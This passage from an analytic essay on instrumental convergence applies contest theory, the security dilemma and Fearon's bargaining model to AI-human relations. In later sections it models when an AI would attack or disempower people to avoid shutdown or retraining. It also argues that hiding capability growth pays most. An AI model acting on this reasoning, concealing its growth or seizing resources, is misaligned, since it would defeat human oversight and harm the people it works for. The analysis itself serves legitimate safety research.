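A similar distinction applies to resources. Some, such as bread, are just as useful however much other people have, while others are useful only if you have more of them, or better ones, than your rivals. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch called the second kind *positional* goods. He observed that if everyone in a crowd stands on tiptoe, nobody sees any better.

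The benefit of having more money sometimes depends on how much others have. Suppose two people are bidding for the only house on a lake, one with $300,000 and the other with $200,000. If the poorer bidder receives another $150,000, she can outbid her rival. If both receive $150,000, the richer one still gets the house but pays more for it. If both spent the extra money on better food or heating instead, both would gain.

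Omohundro's chess robot only wants to win, so computing power is useful to it mainly as an advantage over its opponents. A faster processor helps it less if its opponents get one too. The same processor would be useful to an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi, regardless of what anyone else has. The two agents might still compete for processors, since only one of them can own a given chip. Making more chips would ease that competition, but it wouldn't let both players win a game of chess.

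Whether more of a positional resource gives an agent more options depends on how much others acquire. An agent that triples its computing power while its rivals do the same may be no better able to beat them, even though it would look much more powerful if we counted only what it owns.

People also care about position for its own sake, as when they want a car mainly because it is better than their neighbour's. As Read notes, even this needn't be zero-sum. If two people each think themselves superior and nothing forces them to settle the question, both can be satisfied. The conflict becomes serious when one of them harms the other to prove their superiority.

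### Measuring POWER with several agents

The single-agent version of POWER treats everyone else as part of the environment. In a project that Turner supervised, Jacob Stavrianos extended a simplified version to games. Given the strategies all the players are using, a player's POWER is the best expected payoff it could get by changing only its own action, averaged over the goals it might have.

Stavrianos proved that if the players' payoffs always add up to a constant c, their POWERs add up to at least c. The sum is exactly c if and only if the players are in equilibrium. The bound holds because each player's best possible payoff against the others is at least as large as its actual payoff, and the actual payoffs add up to c. The best possible and actual payoffs are equal for every player only when no player could do better by changing its action.

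Ordinary matching pennies, where c = 0 and each player has only one goal, shows how the sum can be larger:

| Row plays | Column plays | Row's POWER | Column's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | Always heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Always heads | At random | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| At random | At random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, both players have the power to win, because each plays in a way the other could exploit. Stavrianos compares this to a chess game between two beginners, either of whom could win by playing perfectly. As players improve, they stop offering each other such chances, and the sum of their POWERs falls towards c. He therefore suggests that power becomes scarcer as agents become more capable.

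Oddly, Row's POWER under this definition depends only on how Column plays, so Row can't raise it by playing better. In the table, when Column switches from always showing heads to choosing at random, Row's POWER drops from 1 to 0 while Column's stays the same. POWER therefore doesn't measure skill or who is likely to win.

The theorem is also less informative about conflict than it may seem, because each player's POWER in equilibrium is just its expected payoff, and the constant-sum assumption already fixes the total payoff. To learn whether real agents face this kind of scarcity, we would need to know how far their goals conflict. A follow-up post, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, proposes that scarcity depends on how well the players' goals agree, with constant-sum games at one extreme and games in which everyone gets the same payoff at the other.

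Agreement on goals may not be enough for everyone to have as much POWER as possible, though Stavrianos suspects that it is. Suppose two friends with the same goal each get 5 if they meet at a concert, 1 if they meet at a film and 0 if they miss each other. If both are heading for the film, neither can do better by changing plans alone, so each has a POWER of 1, when it could have been 5 if they had coordinated on the concert.

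### Simulations of agents with unrelated goals

Most agents' goals are neither identical nor directly opposed. *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions* (Harris and Suo, 2022) simulated two agents with unrelated goals in a small maze with 31 open squares. One agent represents a human and the other a powerful AI. For every possible pair of positions in the maze, each agent receives its own random reward between 0 and 1.

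The human learns first, without a trained AI in the maze. The researchers then freeze the human's policy and train the AI against it, because they expect a powerful AI to learn much faster than people do. They repeat this for many pairs of reward functions and calculate each agent's average POWER at each pair of positions. A negative correlation between the two agents' POWERs means that positions good for one tend to be bad for the other.

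| Agents | Can pass through each other | Can block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The correlation was negative in all four cases, even though the agents' rewards were unrelated. The human generally had the most POWER when it was at a junction and the AI was in a dead end. The AI also had more POWER at junctions, but the human's position had little effect on the AI's POWER as long as the two could pass through each other.

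Letting the agents block each other had opposite effects on the correlation, depending on how far ahead they looked. Short-sighted agents both lost POWER when they stood side by side, because each was in the other's way. This gave them a shared interest in keeping apart, which made the correlation less negative. For far-sighted agents, the correlation became more negative, because the AI could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. The AI had its highest POWER in exactly the positions where it was about to be able to do this. Harris and Suo saw signs of this option only when γ was above roughly 0.9, and its abrupt appearance surprised them.

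They call the general pattern "instrumental misalignment-by-default" and found that it weakened as the agents' goals became more alike. On a smaller grid, a correlation of about 0.2 between the two agents' rewards was enough to raise the correlation between their POWERs to zero.

However, the agents' goals are more related than the name suggests. Each agent's reward depends on both agents' positions, so the AI can disrupt the human's plans just by moving. If each agent's reward depended only on its own position and the agents could pass through each other, neither could affect the other, and the correlation would be zero. Part of the conflict therefore comes from giving each agent a stake in what the other does. People and companies often have such a stake, but agents can share a world without one.

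The human is also unusually easy to exploit, because it never adjusts its policy after the AI arrives. Harris and Suo describe their results as examples of what can happen, and say they haven't systematically studied how common it is. Two agents that both keep learning might find ways to avoid being trapped, or each might try to trap the other first.

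## Contested resources and the cost of conflict

Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, but fights over resources usually leave the rivals with less in total, because each side uses up money, time and weapons trying to win. A resource that would be valuable if nobody else wanted it may therefore be worth little to an agent that has to compete for it.

### Tullock's contest

A *contest* is a situation in which rivals spend resources to raise their chance of winning a prize, and the spending is lost. The economist Gordon Tullock published the best-known model in 1980. It works like a raffle in which each rival buys as many tickets as it likes and nobody gets a refund. If a rival spends x and the others spend Y between them, its chance of winning the prize V is x/(x + Y), so it expects a net gain of

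V × x/(x + Y) − x.

Spending one more unit adds V × Y/(x + Y)² to the first term, so the rival should keep spending until this falls to 1. If n equal rivals all spend the same amount, then Y = (n − 1)x, and the condition gives

x = V × (n − 1)/n².

With a prize of 100 and two rivals, each spends 25, wins half the time and nets 50 − 25 = 25 on average. If they had split the prize without fighting over it, each would have had 50.

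| Rivals | Each spends | Total spending | Each nets | Equal split without a contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 | 33.3 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 10 |

Two rivals would both gain by agreeing to spend only 5 each, which would net them 45 each. But a rival that expects the other to spend 5 does best by spending about 17, which gives it a 78 percent chance of winning and a net gain of about 60. The agreement therefore won't last unless something enforces it. An agent that expected to net 60 would be relying on premise 5, that nobody else changes their behaviour in response, when it would net only 25 once both had adjusted.

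In some contests, outspending a rival by a little raises the chance of winning by more than it would in a raffle. Tullock's model can represent this by raising each rival's spending to a power R before comparing them. Two rivals then each spend R/4 of the prize, so at R = 2 they use up all of it. Early writers thought that rivals might spend more than the prize at higher R. *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1993) proves that their total spending doesn't exceed the prize on average in any equilibrium. Each rival can always spend nothing, so it won't follow a strategy that loses money on average.

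### Overspending in experiments

People in laboratories often do follow such strategies. In the first experiment on Tullock's contest, in 1989, Millner and Pratt had pairs of people compete for $8. In equilibrium each person spends $2, but average spending was significantly higher. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 such studies and found significant overspending in 28. Median spending across the studies was 72 percent above the equilibrium. At that rate, two people competing for a prize of 100 would each spend 43 and net an average of 7.

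Overspending increases with the number of rivals. In an experiment by Lim and colleagues that Sheremeta describes, people overspent by 30 percent in groups of two, 61 percent in groups of four and 230 percent in groups of nine. The formula above puts total spending in these groups at about 65, 121 and 293 percent of the prize.

Wrong guesses about a rival's spending can't explain spending of 43 in the two-player contest for 100. The best reply to a rival that spends Y is √(100Y) − Y, which is never more than 25, so spending 43 doesn't maximise a player's expected winnings, whatever the player believes about the rival.

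Sheremeta thinks mistakes are part of the explanation. In one of his experiments, groups of four competed for a prize of 120, and equilibrium spending was 22.5 each. Participants with a budget of 60 spent 29.3 on average, and those with 40 spent 21.0. This is roughly what we would expect if many of them chose almost at random, though people with more money may also be more willing to spend it. Some people also seem to enjoy winning, since over 40 percent of participants still paid to compete when Sheremeta offered a prize of 0.

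An agent that makes no mistakes and values only the prize, not winning itself, would have no reason to overspend, so these results may apply more to people than to agents in general. Sheremeta (2018) reports in *Experimental Research on Contests* that most of the model's predictions about how spending changes with the circumstances hold up, even though people spend more than it predicts.

### The paradox of power

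The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued in 1991 that the poorer side in a conflict often improves its position relative to the richer side. He called this the *paradox of power*, since we might expect the richer side to win most contests and become richer still. In his model, each side divides its resources between producing goods and fighting over everything the two sides produce.

Suppose one side has 80 units of resources and the other has 20. Each unit put into production makes one unit of goods, and each side's share of the goods is proportional to its fighting effort raised to the power R, as before.

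| | Richer side | Poorer side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources at the start | 80 | 20 | 4 to 1 |
| Income if R = 1 | 30.6 | 24.7 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Income if R = 4 | 41.8 | 7.6 | 5.5 to 1 |

When R = 1, the poorer side puts all 20 units into fighting and the richer side puts in about 25. The poorer side has little reason to produce, because it would add little to the total and have to share it. Fighting gets it a large share of what the richer side makes. The poorer side ends up with more than it started with, while the richer side loses over 60 percent of what it could have produced in peace.

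The paradox fails when fighting is decisive enough. At R = 4, the richer side puts about 31 units into fighting, against the poorer side's 20, and takes 85 percent of the goods. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, in *The Paradox of Power*, likewise conclude that the richer side gains relative to the poorer side only when conflict is highly decisive. The model also assumes that each side's whole output can be contested. A rich side that could protect its goods using few resources would keep more of them.

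Becoming more productive can have a similar drawback. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, note that a side's share of the output can fall as its productivity rises. Suppose both sides have 100 units and R = 1. If each unit produces 1, each side puts 50 units into fighting and gets 50. If one side then learns to produce 2 with each unit, it gives up twice as much output for each unit it puts into fighting, so it fights less. Its share falls to 41 percent. Its income rises from 50 to 62, while its rival's rises from 50 to 88. Alone, it would have gone from 100 to 200 with the same discovery.

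### The security dilemma

A side may also arm without wanting to take anything. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis described the *security dilemma*, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. He pointed out that a homeowner who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars. But Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, and that navy could also threaten other countries' coasts, trade and colonies.

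Suppose two states both prefer peace without weapons. The table gives one state's payoff, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | The other stays unarmed | The other arms |
|---|---|---|
| Stay unarmed | 4 | 0 |
| Arm | 3 | 2 |

Both states do best if neither arms. But a state that stays unarmed gets nothing if the other arms, so it will take that risk only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other won't. Each may arm for fear that the other will, leaving both with 2. This is a version of the *Stag Hunt*. In the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, arming would be better for each state whatever the other did, so even complete trust wouldn't keep them unarmed if they played only once.

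Jervis quotes a British army memorandum from 1903 about whether to build a railway near the Persian-Afghan border. Its author reasoned that if Russia built one too, Britain would have spent a lot of money and be no better off, but that it would be much worse off if only Russia built. He recommended building. He never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build, which corresponds to the 4 in our table.

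The danger depends heavily on how much a state would lose by wrongly trusting the other. If we raise the 0 in the table to 1.5, a state can stay unarmed as long as it sees at least a one-in-three chance that the other will too. Jervis thought this helped to explain why Britain, an island, was more relaxed about unrest in Europe after the Napoleonic Wars than Austria, which had strong neighbours on all sides. A state that is hard to conquer can wait to see what others do, but if it is safe only because it is much stronger than everyone else, it will frighten them.

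Jervis also argued that the security dilemma is milder when defence is easier than attack and others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. General-purpose resources, such as money and computing power, don't meet the second condition well. They are useful to an agent because they serve so many ends, but that also makes it hard for a rival to tell what the agent will use them for.

### Why fight when a deal would be better?

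The security dilemma explains why states waste money on weapons, but not why they use them. War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so there should be a deal that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) showed when such a deal exists and asked what could stop rational leaders from reaching it.

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60 percent chance of winning all of it, and the war costs each side 10. A expects 60 − 10 = 50 from war and B expects 40 − 10 = 30. Both therefore prefer any division that gives A between 50 and 70. In general, if A wins with probability p and the costs are c_A and c_B, A's share can be anywhere between

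100p − c_A and 100p + c_B.

The range of settlements that both sides prefer to war is as wide as the total cost of the war. Fearon's result that such a range exists assumes that the sides don't enjoy gambling and that they can divide the prize. He doubted that indivisible prizes explain many wars, since states can pay each other or link one dispute to another.

Power is useful to A here even if nobody fights. If A's chance of winning rises to 80 percent, the range shifts to between 70 and 90. But A benefits only if B knows about the increase, and Fearon thought this kind of ignorance was one of the two main ways bargaining could fail. Suppose A's chance is still 60 percent, but B wrongly believes its own chance is 70 percent. B then won't accept less than 60, and A won't accept less than 50, so they can't agree on how to divide 100.

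Telling B the truth may not help, because A would want to exaggerate its strength whatever the truth was. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's leaders knew more than Russia's about how the two armies compared, and Russia refused to make serious concessions. The Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and Japan could have ruined its plan to win by explaining it. Secret power can't help an agent get a better deal without a war, even if it would help the agent win one.

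The other main obstacle is that the sides may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose A's chance of winning is 75 percent if it strikes first, but only 45 percent if B does. A will refrain from attacking only if it gets at least 65, and B only if it gets at least 45. Each would prefer many peaceful divisions to a war in which both attack at once, but every division leaves at least one side better off attacking first. Fearon doubted that this advantage had often been large enough to cause a war by itself. Even in July 1914, he found no leaders who reasoned that one side would want to attack whatever settlement they reached.

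Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's obstacles are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular dispute ends in war is partly a matter of chance.

### Attacking a rival before it grows

The commitment problem that matters most for the argument about resources arises when one side is getting stronger. Suppose two sides contest a prize that yields 100 in each of five periods. They are equally strong now, but one is growing, and from the next period the other will have only a 20 percent chance of winning a war. War costs each side 10, and the winner keeps all the remaining income.

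If the declining side attacks now, it expects

0.5 × 500 − 10 = 240.

If the declining side waits, it can get at most the whole 100 in the first period. From the next period on, the rising side could expect 0.8 × 400 − 10 = 310 from war, so it won't settle for less. That leaves at most 90 for the declining side, or 190 in total, so the declining side attacks.

The rising side also expects 240 from this war, which is less than the 250 it would get if both stayed equally strong and split the income. It would like to promise the declining side a generous share in later periods, but both know it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. It would therefore gain by giving up its growth in a way the other side could rely on.

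The rising side needn't give up all of its expected gain in strength. If the declining side's future chance of winning fell only to 32.5 percent, the best credible deal would be worth 110 + 0.325 × 400 = 240 to the declining side, the same as war. The rising side could then keep the peace by handing over the whole first period's income, and would end up with 260. Fearon notes that in European politics, states that gained territory were sometimes expected to let their rivals make gains too, which reduced the rivals' reason to attack.

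*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a general condition for such wars. The sides can't avoid fighting if the amount one side could secure by force rises by more than peace would save. In our example, the rising side could secure 240 now and 310 in the next period, a rise of 70, while peace saves only the 20 that war would cost the two sides together. If war cost each side 40, the rise would still be 70, but peace would save 80 and the sides could reach a deal.

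The declining side in this example attacks to avoid the bad terms it would have to accept in peace, not because it expects the other side to attack later. Fearon thinks a similar fear made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, when Russia's army was growing, though he doesn't think it caused the war by itself.

A concession can create the same problem if it makes the other side stronger. In 1939, Stalin demanded some small islands from Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. An agent that asks for a useful resource may therefore meet more resistance than the resource seems to justify, because giving it up weakens the owner in later disputes.

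Powell describes another reason for war, which doesn't depend on growth. Suppose two equal sides each have to spend 25 on weapons in every period to deter the other. Over five periods, each then gets 5 × (50 − 25) = 125 from peace. If one side attacks in the first period and the winner no longer needs weapons, the attacker's expected payoff is 250 − 25 − 10 = 215. Both would do better if they disarmed, but neither can rely on the other to stay disarmed.

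### Would a powerful AI trade or take?

Some of Omohundro's critics argued that AI systems would find trade and cooperation as useful as resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that, in their model, an agent trades only while trading gains it more than taking the resources would. They think an AI that wasn't much stronger than humanity as a whole might well trade, but that one with a decisive advantage would take what it could, unless its goals gave it a reason not to.

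Fearon's model suggests that this comparison is incomplete, because people who expected an attack could offer the AI better terms. If the AI would have a 50 percent chance of winning a resource worth 100, and fighting would cost each side 10, both would prefer any deal that gave the AI between 40 and 60. But if the AI were much stronger, with a 95 percent chance of winning and a cost of only 1, it would accept nothing below 94. Both sides would still prefer some deals to war, but those deals would leave people with at most 6.

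The AI's goals also affect how attractive a deal is. In *Omohundro's "Basic AI Drives" and Catastrophic Risks*, Carl Shulman (2010) considered when an AI would do better by cooperating with humans than by attacking them. Suppose people offer an AI a secure 10 percent of all resources, and attacking would give it an even chance of seizing everything. An AI that values each unit equally should attack, since it would gain 50 percent on average. If the AI could achieve 90 percent of what it wants with the 10 percent, it should accept the offer, since that is worth more to it than an even chance of complete success.

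In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose a way to make such deals last. They argue that people and AI systems with different goals could by default be in a Prisoner's Dilemma. People would have reason to shut down or retrain an AI, and the AI would have reason to disempower them first. Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that both sides could profit from continuing to trade.

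Suppose trade is worth 10 to the AI per period, while a successful attack would bring it 60 at once and end all trade. The AI should keep trading if it expects more than six further periods of trade. However, the gain from attacking is likely to grow as the AI becomes more capable, and the property it earns could speed this up. At some point the AI might do better by attacking than by trading. People who foresaw this would be in the position of the declining side in our example. Legal rights could therefore reduce the danger only for a time, unless the value of trade grew at least as fast as the gain from attacking.

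In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model and concludes that both of Fearon's main obstacles could be unusually serious. People find it hard to measure what AI systems can do or to understand how they reason, so the two sides could easily disagree about who would win. AI capabilities may also rise quickly and in jumps, and promises about the future are least credible when they do. His remedies include better measurement and limits on how fast capabilities improve. In the five-period example, limiting the growth makes peace possible.

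This argument assumes that "AI" and "humanity" are two sides that can each act as one. Real AI systems might have conflicting goals, and some people might side with an AI against other people. This could create many more possible deals, but also many more rivals for the same resources.

### Deterring a race for powerful AI

States could also fight each other over AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state about to gain a dominant lead in AI would threaten its rivals' security so severely that they would sabotage its projects, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and hope that the threat of sabotage will discourage states from seeking such a lead.

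In the five-period example, if the declining side could stop its rival's growth by sabotage instead of war, and each side lost 5 as a result, both would end up with 245 rather than 240. A rising side that expected to be sabotaged would do better still by not trying to grow, because it would keep the full 250.

Jason Ross Arnold (2025) objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that the plan works only if states can tell what their rivals are doing. A state might miss a rival's breakthrough, or mistake harmless research for one and attack needlessly.

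The example shows how demanding the requirement is. Suppose the rising side pretends to accept an even split while growing in secret. If it succeeds, it gets 50 in the first period and at least 310 afterwards, for a total of at least 360. If the other side finds out in time and attacks, it gets 240. Secret growth is therefore better on average than the 250 it would get by honestly accepting the split, unless the chance of discovery is above about 92 percent.

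The declining side can work this out too. Peace will bring it at most 50 + 90 = 140 if its rival is growing in secret, and 250 if its rival is honest. Attacking will bring it 240, so it should attack if it thinks there is more than about a 9 percent chance that its rival is growing. A rising side that had honestly given up its growth would then be attacked anyway, because it couldn't prove that it had done so. Sabotage that let a state attack with smaller losses would make matters worse in one respect, since the state would attack on weaker evidence.

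### When acquisition still pays

Resources can still be a good investment when agents compete for them. In Tullock's contest for a prize of 100, two equal rivals net 25 each, and a rival that stayed out would get nothing. An agent can gain much more if each unit of effort costs it less than it costs its rival.

| Agent's cost per unit of effort | Agent's chance of winning | Agent spends | Agent nets | Rival nets |
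|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 1/4 | 80% | 16 | 64 | 4 |
| 1/10 | 91% | 8 | 83 | 1 |

The agent that is better at competing wins more often and also uses fewer resources in the fight, because its rival has less reason to resist. The opposite happened to the side that became more productive, because being better at making things gave it more to lose from fighting.

Such an advantage can also grow. *Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2025) models how groups of rivals build up power over time. It finds that a player who starts well ahead tends to pull further away, because the others would need too many resources to catch up quickly. Closely matched players build up power at similar rates, so they all use up resources and none gets ahead.

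An agent that is already far ahead may be able to grow openly as well. If the declining side in the five-period example had only a 10 percent chance of winning a war now and none later, it would expect 40 from war and could get up to 110 from peace, so it wouldn't need to attack. But the rising side would gain little by growing further. It could already expect 440 from war, and it couldn't get more than 460 while its rival could secure 40 by fighting.

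The largest gains go to an agent that grows before anyone can respond, either by hiding its growth or by growing very suddenly. In the five-period example, this yields at least 360, compared with 250 from restraint and 240 from a war. If the growth also brought the agent close to what Tarsney calls absolute power, its rivals' later responses would hardly matter. An agent that tries this and fails may face rivals who trust it much less and now have a reason to attack.
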